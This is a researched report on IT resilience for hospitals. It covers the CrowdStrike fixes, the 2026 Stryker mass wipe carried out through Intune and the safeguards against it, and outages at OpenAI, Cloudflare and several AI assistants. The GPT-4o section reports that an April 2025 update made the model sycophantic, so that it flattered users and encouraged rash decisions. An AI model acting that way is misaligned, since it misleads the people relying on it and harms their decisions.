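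Suppose, as an illustration, that r is one in a million, c is 1,000 and the first stage lasts an hour. Waiting is then worthwhile if more than one update in 1,000 is faulty, which would be a very poor record for a company that sends out updates all the time. With a first stage of ten minutes, the threshold falls to one in 6,000. A short first stage therefore gives most of the protection against faults that crash computers immediately, with only a small loss of security. The calculation slightly understates the case for waiting, because it treats millions of simultaneous crashes as no worse than the same number spread over a year.

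The chance r also depends on the update. CrowdStrike sent the file of 19 July to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would have done its customers very little harm. It might make sense to release an update faster if it blocks an attack already under way.

Microsoft has long used staged releases for its own security product, Defender for Endpoint, which receives updates daily. Microsoft says it lets customers update critical servers less often and recommends undoing an update only as a last resort. A hospital that follows this approach gives its most important servers new protection last, which is probably right if other security measures, such as a divided network, make those servers hard to reach.

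### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike had fixed the immediate error by 27 July 2024. It began checking the number of fields whenever it built a new sensor, and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also hired two outside firms to review its code. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes the broader changes that followed, and Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) sets out new rules for security companies and new recovery tools for Windows.

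| Change | Company | What it does | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on the number of fields | CrowdStrike | Prevents the error of 19 July | Fix for existing sensors due by 9 August 2024 |
| Staged rollout of rule files | CrowdStrike | Widens a release only if computers stay healthy | In use by July 2025 |
| Customer control of rule files | CrowdStrike | Lets customers set separate schedules for groups of machines, or stay on one version | Available by July 2025 |
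| Sensor self-recovery | CrowdStrike | Detects repeated crashes and switches to a safe mode | In use by July 2025 |
| Gradual updates for security products | Microsoft | Requires partner companies to release updates in stages and monitor the results | Required by June 2025 |
| Quick machine recovery | Microsoft | Sends a repair to computers that cannot start | Release planned for summer 2025 |
| Cloud Rebuild | Microsoft | Reinstalls Windows from the recovery environment | Still experimental in September 2026 |
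| Windows endpoint security platform | Microsoft | Lets security products work outside the kernel | Released on 17 November 2026 |

The staged rollout is probably the most useful of these changes, because it also limits the damage from faults nobody anticipated. Most of the evidence that the changes work comes from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. CrowdStrike said in June 2025 that it met all of Microsoft's new requirements, but outsiders cannot easily tell how long each stage lasts or how many crashes would stop a release.

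When customers control their updates, a hospital can keep its rule files on one version to avoid the next faulty update, but it will also miss new protection. If the IT department forgets to update the files, the hospital's computers will slowly become as exposed as the unpatched ones in the NHS in 2017. Delaying updates to critical machines by a few hours is safer, because the updates still arrive automatically.

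Quick machine recovery addresses the problem that a faulty update can spread remotely but may have to be repaired by hand. If many computers fail to start, Microsoft can send a fix through the recovery environment, a small separate system that runs when Windows cannot. The feature is on by default in Windows 11 Home, but organisations that use the Pro or Enterprise editions have to enable it. A hospital therefore needs to enable it before an outage and check that its computers can reach the network from the recovery environment. The feature also gives Microsoft another way to change a very large number of computers at once, so it needs the same precautions as any other control plane.

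Giret (2026), in *Microsoft is Testing New File Removal Options for Windows 11's Cloud Rebuild*, reports that the experimental feature can now remove all the files on a computer before reinstalling Windows. That would suit a ward computer that stores nothing important, but not a machine with the only copy of someone's work.

Moving security software out of the kernel has taken longest. Microsoft's *What's next* explains that the new platform notifies security products of activity such as file changes and program launches, and lets them block it without running their own code in the kernel. CrowdStrike expects Falcon to support the platform in the first quarter of 2027, but describes the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel protection. Microsoft's own Defender is due on the platform in the same quarter, but only as a preview.

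CrowdStrike wants to stay in the kernel because attackers operate there too, by exploiting some of the tens of thousands of legitimate drivers with kernel access. Security software with less access than the attacker could miss the attack or fail to stop it. This is a real problem, although CrowdStrike also has a commercial reason to keep capabilities that took years to build. Microsoft has mixed interests as well, since it sells a competing product and would control the platform its rivals depend on.

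Falcon could use the kernel less without giving it up. A faulty rule outside the kernel could still do serious damage, for instance by blocking the program that opens patient records on every ward computer. But the computers would keep running, so CrowdStrike could send a fix the same way it sent the faulty rule.

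## Stryker, 2026: a device management system used to wipe its own fleet

In March 2026 intruders attacked Stryker, an American maker of hospital beds, surgical tools, joint implants and ambulance heart monitors. According to most reports, they took over an administrator's account and used Microsoft Intune, Stryker's own device management service, to erase tens of thousands of laptops and phones. The damage was similar to that caused by CrowdStrike's faulty file, but deliberate. Stryker says its medical products kept working, but for weeks it struggled to take orders, run its factories and ship goods.

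### Three hours on 11 March

The most detailed account of the wipe came from the security news site BleepingComputer, which cited a person familiar with the incident. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) summarises its report. According to that report, the intruders compromised an administrator account and created a new account with the Global Administrator role, which has the most authority over an organisation's Microsoft services. Between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC, they sent Intune's ordinary wipe command to nearly 80,000 devices.

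It was between 1 and 4 a.m. in Michigan, where Stryker has its headquarters, and people were getting up for work in Ireland, its largest base outside the United States. Krebs on Security (2026) cited Irish news reports that the company sent more than 5,000 workers home that day and that staff were following developments on WhatsApp, as NHS staff had in 2017. An anonymous source told the site that the intruders had used Intune. Self-described Stryker employees on Reddit said they had been told urgently to uninstall it, which would have taken any surviving phones out of the intruders' reach.

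If Intune's limit of 100 devices per command applied, wiping 80,000 devices took 800 commands, or about one every 13 seconds for three hours. The intruders had probably automated the work. At that speed, they could have erased all of the roughly 14,500 devices at ECU Health, a North Carolina hospital system, in about 33 minutes.

### Confirmed, reported and claimed

In its alert a week later, CISA confirmed that the attack had affected Stryker's Microsoft environment. It did not say how many devices the intruders had erased or how they had got in. The alert told organisations to tighten their Intune settings, and Microsoft and Stryker contributed to it, so it is fairly strong evidence that Intune was involved. In late April Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops, according to MedTech Dive.

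A group called Handala took credit within hours. It claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, shut offices in 79 countries and stolen 50 terabytes of data. These numbers look inflated. Stryker's website listed 56,000 employees in 61 countries, so Handala was claiming nearly four devices per employee and offices in more countries than the company had staff in. The press figure of 80,000 devices is about 1.4 per employee. That would fit Lobo's 40,000 laptops plus a similar number of phones, though he gave no count of phones.

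The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence* nevertheless repeated the larger number as fact, saying the hackers had destroyed company data on more than 200,000 devices.

The Justice Department identified Handala as a front for Iran's intelligence ministry and announced on 19 March that it had seized four of the ministry's websites. Handala had described the attack as revenge, partly for a missile strike on an Iranian school on 28 February that killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Unlike a ransomware gang, an attacker who wants revenge has no reason to keep the victim's data recoverable, so a command that erases everything suits its purpose.

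### The malicious file

On 15 March, Stryker wrote in *Customer Updates* (2026), a web page it kept adding to, that there was no evidence of malware on its systems. It corrected this on 23 March, saying that it and Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found a malicious file that the intruders used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread to other machines, inside or outside the company.

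In its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors on the same day, Stryker also corrected its early statement that the disruption was confined to its Microsoft environment. It now said the disruption had affected the corporate network "including but not limited to" that environment.

The early headlines about an attack without malware were therefore only partly right. The wipe itself apparently needed none, but the intruders had used a malicious file to stay hidden beforehand, and security software had at least a chance of detecting that file before the wipe began. The Justice Department called the event a "destructive malware attack", which suggests that malware did the erasing, but nothing Stryker has described supports that.

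### How the intruders got in

The best public lead on how the attackers got in is a set of old stolen passwords. Alon Gal of Hudson Rock, a company that collects data on stolen logins, searched records from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers. He found logins for Stryker administrator accounts, and dozens more for other Microsoft services and for device management. Most were months or years old, which he said gave Stryker ample time to change them, according to SecurityWeek's *Iranian Hackers Likely Used Malware-Stolen Credentials in Stryker Breach*.

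Coalition, a cyber insurer, also considered stolen logins a credible root cause, provided they still worked in March. The logins it discussed included some for the IT help desk's system and a vault of privileged passwords. With those, an intruder could learn who held which role and which systems mattered most.

But Notebookcheck pointed out that this was not a confirmed forensic finding and Stryker had not verified it. Logins from large companies turn up in such records all the time, so their presence does not show that anyone used them here. Hudson Rock and Coalition also sell services that protect against this sort of theft. The theory is plausible, but it has not been established as the cause.

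Stryker was still investigating on 9 April. Coalition doubts that the first compromised computer will ever be identified, because the intruders may have erased it.

### Why the laptops obeyed

Security software such as Falcon or Microsoft Defender looks for programs that behave like an attack, and a remote wipe shows very few signs of one. The command comes over the usual encrypted connection from the management service in which the owner enrolled the laptop, and Windows erases the disk with its own reset function. The laptop can check that the command came from Intune, but not whether an administrator or somebody else using the administrator's account sent it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre described the result as turning "a legitimate tool into a kill switch".

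Companies use remote wipes to erase data from stolen laptops and to clear devices when staff leave, so security software that refused every wipe would block legitimate ones too. AdminDroid, which sells Microsoft administration software, notes that a wipe can take effect instantly and that one mistaken click can erase the wrong person's device.

A single laptop also cannot detect the attack, because it receives only one wipe command. The pattern was visible only at the console, which was sending hundreds of wipes a minute in the middle of the American night. Even with an alarm there, a team that took half an hour to react would have lost about 13,000 devices at the reported average rate.

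A limit on wipes per hour would work even if nobody was awake. If Intune had allowed 100 an hour, the intruders could have erased 300 devices in three hours instead of 80,000, and few organisations ever have a legitimate need to wipe devices faster than that. CISA's alert does not recommend such a limit. The limit would help most if only Microsoft could raise it, since an intruder with the customer's highest privileges could presumably change any setting the customer controls.

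Personal phones were also at risk. An employee quoted in the Irish press said that anyone with Microsoft Outlook on a personal phone had lost its contents. Forrester's *From Operating Rooms To iPhones* describes social media posts in which people who said they worked for Stryker reported losing photos, financial records, password managers and the apps that generate login codes. Losing those apps could slow recovery, because people need them to sign in again. An employer that lets staff read work email on their own phones usually needs only to remove that email, so it has little reason to keep the power to erase everything else.

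### Orders, factories and operations

Stryker had to regain access to its systems before it could repair them. A wiped laptop can often set itself up again from Intune once its owner signs in, but that is safe only after the company has removed the intruders from Intune. The damage was also harder to undo than that of the CrowdStrike outage, because restarting a wiped laptop loads only a factory copy of Windows.

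Electronic ordering went down, so hospitals placed orders by hand through Stryker's sales representatives. Becker's Hospital Review's *Stryker takes temporary financial hit from cyberattack* reports that manufacturing stopped for nearly three weeks. Whooley's *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (2026) reports that ordering was back and most manufacturing had resumed by late March. In an update to investors dated 9 April, 29 days after the attack, Stryker reported that it was fully operational (*Form 8-K/A*, 2026).

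Delays to personalised implants caused the clearest trouble for patients. Hospitals can stock standard hip implants, but a part made for one person's anatomy has no substitute. Stryker acknowledged that some patient-specific operations planned for the week of 16 March had been rescheduled because of shipping delays, but did not say how many. Its finance chief, Preston Wells, later told investors that the postponed surgery would take place over the next three quarters, so some patients may have waited for months.

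Many other operations went ahead. Stryker's Mako robot, which surgeons use for hip, knee and shoulder replacements, does not connect to a network. Staff could still use operating plans they had already downloaded. For knee replacements, they could also carry a patient's scan to the robot on a disc and plan the operation there. This manual procedure worked, at least for those operations, because the robot had never relied on the company's servers.

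The attack cut into first-quarter sales, which grew by 2.6% to $6 billion, after growing by between 10% and nearly 12% in every quarter of 2025. Growth of 10% would have brought in roughly $430 million more. An analyst at RBC Capital Markets put the shortfall against market expectations at about $317 million. MedTech Dive reports that Stryker declined to give its own estimate.

Some of this was a matter of accounting. Wells explained that surgeons had used Stryker's products in operations, but the company could not record the revenue while its systems were down. Sales in the second quarter rose 9.4% to $6.6 billion, according to *Stryker’s net sales climb 9.4% to $6.6B* in Becker's Spine Review. That put first-half sales about 6% above the previous year's, so by the summer Stryker had returned to its usual rate of growth but had not yet made up all the missing sales. Lobo said he could not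 think of any business that the company had lost for good.

### The products that kept working

Stryker published a long series of answers to hospitals asking whether its products were safe. The answers are useful evidence of how far a company can separate the systems its staff use from those its customers use.

| Product | What it does | Where it runs | Why it was unaffected, by Stryker's account |
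|---|---|---|---|
| care.ai | AI monitoring of hospital rooms | Google Cloud | Its cloud is separate from the corporate systems |
| Vocera Ease | Messages to patients' families | Amazon's cloud | Its cloud is separate, although it uses a Microsoft login service |
| Vocera Voice | Hands-free calls between staff | Customers' own servers | It does not need a connection to Stryker |
| LIFEPAK | Heart monitoring and defibrillation | The device itself | It has its own security and is independent of Stryker's network |
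| Connected beds | Reporting the state of a bed | The device itself | The same as for LIFEPAK |
| SurgiCount | Counting sponges during surgery | A separate cloud | It has no link to the corporate Microsoft systems and can work offline for up to 30 days |

Stryker said that some Vocera products were not vulnerable to this kind of attack because they run on Linux. That is true of a command aimed at Windows laptops, but an intruder with the right administrator's login can erase a Linux server too. Stryker also said that the systems and connections it uses to maintain those products were isolated from the ones under attack. This is a stronger reason, because it means that the corporate administrator's account had no authority over them.

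It is unclear whether the intruders could have disrupted Vocera Ease. The product uses Entra ID, the Microsoft service that checks logins, and Global Administrator is an Entra ID role. Stryker said this component was not part of the attack, but did not say whether the product has its own Entra ID directory or shares the corporate one. A corporate administrator could not have touched the product if its directory is separate, but if it is shared, the intruders may have had the power to lock out every user and not used it.

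Some of the separation may be a by-product of acquisitions. Stryker bought Vocera in 2022 and care.ai in 2024, and both companies had already built their products on other clouds. Change Healthcare, a recently acquired business, had kept a login portal that did not meet its new owner's standards, but at Stryker, keeping acquired products apart seems to have protected them. Moving them all onto the corporate systems would have saved money and made them easier to inspect, but it might also have let the same account reach them.

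This account comes mainly from Stryker, which had a strong commercial reason to reassure hospitals. The company made most of its statements about its products in the first three days, when it was also saying that it had found no malware. It later corrected the malware statement but did not change the ones about products. Unit 42 reported no evidence that the intruders had reached customer, supplier or partner systems. That supports Stryker's account, but Unit 42 was working for Stryker, and intruders who hide their activity leave less evidence.

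Separation also did not help hospitals that needed a delivery, because Stryker's factories and warehouses relied on the corporate network. Forrester observed that the attack knocked out plants, field service and support as well as email.

### Hospitals that disconnected anyway

Cline's *From medicine to ambulances* reports that on the morning of 11 March, paramedics across Maryland could not send heart traces to hospitals through LIFENET, Stryker's transmission network. A trace sent from the ambulance lets a hospital prepare to open a blocked artery before the patient arrives, which can save several minutes while heart muscle is dying. Maryland's emergency medical agency called LIFENET "non-functional in most parts of the state", according to Hilco Global's *When the Ambulance Can’t Call Ahead*.

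Stryker gave a different account on 12 March, saying that LIFENET was working normally and that some hospitals and makers of ambulance record software might have paused their own connections. Prosecutors also wrote that the attack had led some Maryland hospitals to suspend their links to the company out of fear. Both accounts could be true, since a paramedic whose trace does not arrive cannot tell whether LIFENET has failed or the hospital has disconnected from it. The evidence suggests that disconnection was the main cause, but nobody has published figures that would settle the question.

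Either way, the effect on patients was similar. Prosecutors quoted by The Record said that clinicians were told to rely on the radio and verbal descriptions, and that the attack interfered with emergency care in some cases. They did not report that any patient died or suffered lasting harm as a result, and they have some reason to stress the seriousness of an attack they are investigating.

Boston Children's Hospital made a similar choice about its staff communications. Healthcare Innovation's *Rapid Response* (2026) reports that the hospital shut down its communications platform after the attack and had secure messaging running through Epic, its health record supplier, the same day. It had already been planning to introduce Epic's system over several months. A hospital that had not already begun preparing a replacement would have found the switch much harder, as customers of Change Healthcare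 did.

These hospitals had little information when they decided. Nearly 24 hours after the wipe began, Stryker first said on its web page that Vocera and one LIFEPAK model were safe. It addressed LIFENET after about 37 hours, and the permanent connections between Stryker and hospitals' Vocera servers after about 64. Stryker may have told some customers sooner by phone. Anyone who remembered Heritage Valley's claim that NotPetya had arrived through a supplier's permanent connection would have had good reason to disconnect before asking Stryker whether it was safe to stay connected.

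A hospital could make the decision easier by accepting heart traces through a gateway that rejects everything else. It could then disconnect the supplier's maintenance links and still receive the traces.

### Fewer and narrower administrator accounts

CISA's three recommendations follow advice that Microsoft (2026) had published four days earlier. The first is to give administrators narrower roles, a principle known as least privilege. If Stryker's 80,000 devices had been divided equally among 20 regional administrators, an intruder with one of their accounts could have wiped about 4,000.

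This protects against the theft of an ordinary administrator's account, but a Global Administrator's authority covers every region. The reported sequence suggests that the intruders' original account could either appoint a Global Administrator or be used to gain that power. Microsoft advises customers to keep Global Administrator accounts few, not to use them for daily work, and to grant the highest powers only for a limited time. An intruder who steals a login without special powers then has to request them, which gives somebody a chance to notice or refuse.

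Narrow roles tend to widen over time. An administrator covers for a sick colleague in another region, receives the extra access, and keeps it. Someone also needs access to the whole fleet, for example to send an urgent patch, and that account remains worth stealing. In an emergency at night, the person on duty may lack authority over the affected site and have to find someone who has it.

### Logins that a fake page cannot capture

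The second recommendation is phishing-resistant login for administrators. Usually, a physical key or a chip in the computer proves the user's identity to the genuine website and does not respond to an imitation. If the intruders did get in with old passwords from infostealer records, this would very probably have stopped them, because the passwords would not have worked without the key or chip.

It would not stop an intruder who controls the administrator's own computer. After someone logs in, the browser keeps a token as proof of the login, and malware can steal that token. Microsoft recommends that administrators use separate, better-protected computers for their most powerful accounts, and that companies plan how to respond to stolen tokens.

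Microsoft also suggests accepting administrators' logins only from devices that meet the company's security rules. After a mass wipe, this could lock out the administrators who need to start the repair, because Intune keeps the record of which devices comply and the wipe may have erased their laptops too. A company therefore needs at least one emergency account exempt from the rule, with its key in a safe. But each exemption gives attackers another way in, and Microsoft also tells customers to keep exemptions to a minimum. One or two accounts, with an alarm whenever anyone uses them, seem a reasonable compromise.

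### A second administrator for every wipe

Before the attack, Intune could already require a second administrator to approve device wipes. Petri's *Microsoft Intune Expands Policy Approvals and Analytics for Stronger Device Governance* lists wipes among the actions the approval feature covered before Microsoft extended it in February 2026. The feature is optional, and neither Stryker nor CISA has said whether Stryker was using it.

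Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* sets out the steps for approving a device wipe. An administrator requests the wipe and gives a reason. A different administrator, from a group chosen in advance, must approve or reject the request. If it is approved, the first administrator must return to it and complete it before Intune sends the command. Requests from Global Administrators need the same approval.

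Writers disagree about whether requiring approval for wipes would have protected Stryker. Reinhard (2026), in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune*, writes that it would have stopped the attack completely, but later in the same article that the feature gives no protection against an intruder who controls a Global Administrator account. The later statement seems closer to the truth, since the intruders reportedly controlled one. Approval would still have forced them to take more steps, each of which would have left a record and might have set off an alarm, so it could have given Stryker more time. It would have given much better protection if the intruders had held only an ordinary administrator's account.

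Approval can also slow urgent work. Suppose a thief takes a laptop with patient records on a Saturday night, and the administrator on duty requests a wipe. Intune does not notify anyone that a request is waiting, so the administrator has to phone a colleague, wait for the approval, and then complete the request. If nobody acts within three days, the request expires. The delay is easier to accept if the laptop's disk is encrypted, because encryption protects the records in the meantime.

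Whether requiring approval is worth the extra work depends on how often an organisation wipes devices. A hospital group that wipes 300 of its 10,000 devices a year would spend 50 hours a year on approvals if each took ten minutes of staff time. If rebuilding a wiped device took three hours, including the user's lost time, a mass wipe would use up 30,000 hours of people's time. Approval would then be worthwhile if it prevented a mass wipe that had more than a one in 600 chance of happening each year, even before counting cancelled operations. These figures are invented, but most of the approval time would go on single laptops. If Intune required approval only above, say, ten wipes a day, it would save nearly all of the 50 hours. Microsoft's policy instead covers every wipe, regardless of the number of devices.

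The rule can also interfere with other safeguards. Plentics' *Intune Multi Admin Approval* warns that a recent change in how Microsoft enforces it affects automated tools, including those that install patches. If a patch has to wait for approval, the hospital loses some of the speed that makes central management useful. Microsoft also describes a deadlock in which administrators who require approval for role changes too early cannot set up the roles that approval depends on. They have to delete the rule and start again.

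The rule also depends on having enough attentive administrators. An approver who sees dozens of reasonable requests a week may stop reading them. A small hospital with one engineer cannot use the rule properly, because the engineer would have to approve their own requests from a second account, and an intruder on the engineer's computer could do the same. Such a hospital could ask a neighbouring trust or a regional team to act as the second administrator, but this would give an outsider some authority over its devices.

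None of this needs new equipment on the scale of the network rebuilding that HHS has proposed for American hospitals. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, puts removing permanent top-level roles and requiring approval for destructive commands on the first day of its plan for securing Intune. It allows one to two weeks for phishing-resistant login and narrower roles, and two to four weeks for dedicated computers for administrators.

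## AI provider outages, 2024 to 2026

On 11 December 2024, a change meant to make OpenAI's services more reliable disrupted all of them, including ChatGPT, for more than four hours. Since then, routine changes by AI providers or their suppliers have caused several more failures of hosted AI services. In November 2025 and September 2026, ChatGPT and Claude had trouble at the same time, which matters to any hospital that keeps one as a backup for the other.

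### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, groups of servers that the program Kubernetes manages together. Each cluster has its own control plane and a data plane of servers, or nodes, that answer users' requests. To monitor its control planes better, OpenAI installed a new telemetry service, software that collects measurements. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes what went wrong.

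The new service made every node send demanding requests to its cluster's control plane, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. If the work per request is proportional to the number of nodes, the total load is proportional to the square of that number, so a cluster of 5,000 nodes would put 10,000 times as much load on its control plane as a test cluster of 50. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen nothing wrong. It had also checked how much processing power and memory the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

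The rollout began at 2:51 p.m. Pacific Time and reached every cluster in 29 minutes. The control planes of most of the large clusters collapsed, but users did not notice at once. Programs in a cluster find each other through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into network addresses, and OpenAI's DNS depended on the control plane. Each node kept copies of recent addresses, so its programs went on working until the copies expired over about 20 minutes. During that time the services looked healthy and the rollout continued. When the copies expired, the nodes all requested addresses again, which put still more load on the control planes.

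Alerts went off at 3:13, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. OpenAI does not explain why the rollout ran for another four minutes.

Engineers knew the cause but could not at first remove the telemetry service, because doing so required the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked network access to the control planes' administrative functions, and added servers to the control planes. The first cluster recovered at 4:36. Some others stayed slow because all their programs were trying to download what they needed at the same time. ChatGPT fully recovered at 7:01 and the last models at 7:38.

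A staged rollout would have limited the damage only if an early stage had included a large cluster. That stage would also have had to continue until after the stored addresses expired, unless OpenAI was monitoring the control planes as well as the services. A ten-minute first stage would have caught CrowdStrike's faulty file but could have missed this fault.

### Separating the two planes

OpenAI had meant its data plane to keep working without the control plane, a property AWS calls static stability, but DNS was a hidden link between the two. Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, recognised the problem from the clusters at his company, the cloud host Render. He thought that if OpenAI's setup resembled Render's, a couple of lines of configuration could have made the outage much less severe. If so, finding such a link is harder than removing it.

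OpenAI promised to separate the data plane properly from the control plane and to test whether the data plane keeps running without it. It also promised an emergency way for engineers to reach an overloaded control plane, drills in replacing a whole cluster quickly, and staged rollouts for every infrastructure configuration change.

Public evidence that OpenAI finished the separation is hard to find. ZenML, which makes tools for machine-learning teams, describes how OpenAI connected graphics processors in Google's cloud in 2026 while keeping its Kubernetes control planes with its main cloud provider. It is unclear from this account whether the data plane can work without the control plane. The question matters more under this arrangement, because a broken link between the two clouds could now cut nodes off from a working control plane.

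OpenAI's reports on its outages in 2026 give some indirect evidence.

| Date | What went wrong | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | A scheduling system carried out a backlog of queued changes all at once and took many model servers out of service | About 30 minutes |
| 14 July | A routing change sent too much web traffic to a small part of the available capacity | About 40 minutes |
| 23 July | Network maintenance failed at an infrastructure provider, whose automatic defences against attack then caused a second disruption | 6 hours 42 minutes from start to finish |
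| 25 July | A configuration update did not match the version of a service already running, and an automated system later installed it again | 51 minutes, then 34 minutes |

OpenAI does not attribute any of these outages to an overloaded Kubernetes control plane, so they do not show whether the separation works. In the three outages that OpenAI caused itself, its engineers could reach the systems they needed and ended each disruption in under an hour. Better emergency access may explain this, though these faults may also have been easier to undo.

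OpenAI's record on its December 2024 promise about staged rollouts looks weaker. After the outage of 14 July, OpenAI (2026) said it would limit how much traffic a staged rollout can shift at once. After the 25 July outage, OpenAI (2026) said it would test for longer to catch problems before a configuration change reaches all users. OpenAI would have had less need for these new commitments if it had fully kept the earlier one.

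Safeguards contributed to the problems in several cases. Before the March outage, OpenAI (2026) explained, a protective circuit breaker had paused some scheduling. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information, and all those changes ran when the pause ended. In July, engineers undid the faulty update and the service recovered, but a bug kept the deployment system from blocking the update, so it went out again an hour and a half later. The failed maintenance on 23 July, which OpenAI (2026) traced to its provider, was outside OpenAI's own control plane.

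### GPT-4o, April 2025

A fault in how a model behaves can spread in the same way as a fault in a configuration file. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished updating GPT-4o, then its main model, for ChatGPT users. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering people, agreeing with doubtful ideas and encouraging rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

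ChatGPT stayed up throughout, and as Shelby pointed out, uptime checks miss this kind of fault. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's manner seemed slightly off, but the company went with the favourable numbers and later said this was the wrong decision. It had also begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training, which probably favoured agreeable answers. A staged rollout detects only what the company measures, and in this case the fault made the results look better.

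Central control then made the repair easy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, which removed some of the flattery within hours, and then restored the previous version. The repair required no visits to users' computers, whereas technicians at ECU Health had to visit machines in person after the CrowdStrike crash. But ChatGPT users had not been able to refuse the update, and withdrawing it did not undo decisions that people had already made on the model's advice.

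Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API can choose a dated version, which stays the same until OpenAI retires it. A hospital that drafts discharge letters this way can compare a new version with the old one before switching, but it has to do the comparison itself. It needs to check more than whether doctors like the drafts, because they might like a model that agrees too readily with a doctor's mistaken diagnosis.

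### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. Many AI companies put their services behind it. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to come from a program. A file lists the traits, or features, that the model uses. Cloudflare sent a new copy of this file to its whole network every few minutes because the people who write malicious bots change their methods quickly.

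At 11:05 UTC on 18 November Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database that produced the file, and a query that had returned each feature once began returning duplicates. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that handles Cloudflare's traffic could accept at most 200. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the software crashed, and visitors to the affected websites got error pages. Cloudflare (2025) described the file as having doubled, although these figures imply that the number of features more than tripled. Like CrowdStrike's sensor, the software had a fixed limit and no safe way to handle a file that did not fit it.

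Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, one part at a time, but the file went to the whole network at once, so the gradual rollout did not limit the fault to part of the network. It also made the fault harder to find. The query ran every five minutes, sometimes on a part of the database with the new permissions and sometimes on one without them, so the network received both good and bad files and kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which it hosts elsewhere, happened to go down at about the same time.

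The first errors reached customers at 11:28. Cloudflare stopped sending out new files at 14:24, then restored an older file and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

Some customers were still using an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, marking them all as almost certainly bots. Websites that block bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people, and their owners might have taken longer to notice the problem than owners whose pages were all showing errors.

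During the outage, most customers who were not already logged in also could not reach the Cloudflare dashboard, where they might have changed their settings to get around the failure. The login page uses a Cloudflare product to check that the visitor is human, and that product had failed. OpenAI's engineers had a similar problem in 2024, when the repair depended on the system that had broken.

ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by Cisco's network-monitoring business, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected. Their models were probably still running, but many users could not reach them. Some Cloudflare customers changed their DNS records to send visitors straight to their own servers, the first at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. The social network X did so at about 13:40, 50 minutes before the fix. Its visitors then had to connect to more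 distant servers, and the delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Someone waiting for an AI to draft a letter would not notice the extra tenth of a second, so the more serious drawback of bypassing Cloudflare is losing its protection against attacks.

A hospital that used ChatGPT or Claude had to rely on OpenAI or Anthropic to redirect the traffic. The hospital had no contract with Cloudflare and quite possibly did not know that it depended on the company.

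### What Cloudflare changed

Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, Cloudflare had another outage, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. It involved a control flag in the company's global configuration system. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to stop such failures from spreading, and in May 2026 the company reported that it had finished the work.

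Cloudflare now gradually releases most configuration changes to products that handle customers' traffic, and a new internal system called Snapstone watches for problems and automatically reverses bad changes. If software receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. If there is no good one, the software either lets traffic through unchecked or stops it, depending on what Cloudflare has chosen for that product. Letting traffic through is sensible for a bot detector, since a few hours of unwanted bots do less harm than an offline website, but would be a bad choice for a system that checks passwords.

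Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. It releases changes to customers on its free plan first and to the most critical groups later. This limits how many customers a faulty change affects, but it makes free-plan customers, who could include a small clinic, the test group.

Cloudflare built backup ways for its engineers to get into 18 important internal services, and more than 200 of its staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. This addresses the problem of engineers being locked out more directly than anything OpenAI has described in its 2026 outage reports. Cloudflare expects that the November 2025 fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That is plausible, since any machine that loaded the bad file would have shown the problem immediately, but the evidence comes from Cloudflare.

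### Four assistants on one morning

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had trouble at once, and users also reported problems with Google's Gemini. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down together. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026).

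| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6:45 a.m., from users' reports | After about three and a half hours for some services | An outage at its compute centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | First fault fixed at 8:17 a.m.; all trouble over by 9:55 a.m. | A routing error, for the first fault |
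| Gemini | About 7:45 a.m. | About 8:15 a.m. | Google confirmed no widespread outage |

No company has linked its outage to another's. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* both leave open whether the outages had a common cause. But the companies' statements and the timing of the outages make some explanations more likely than others.

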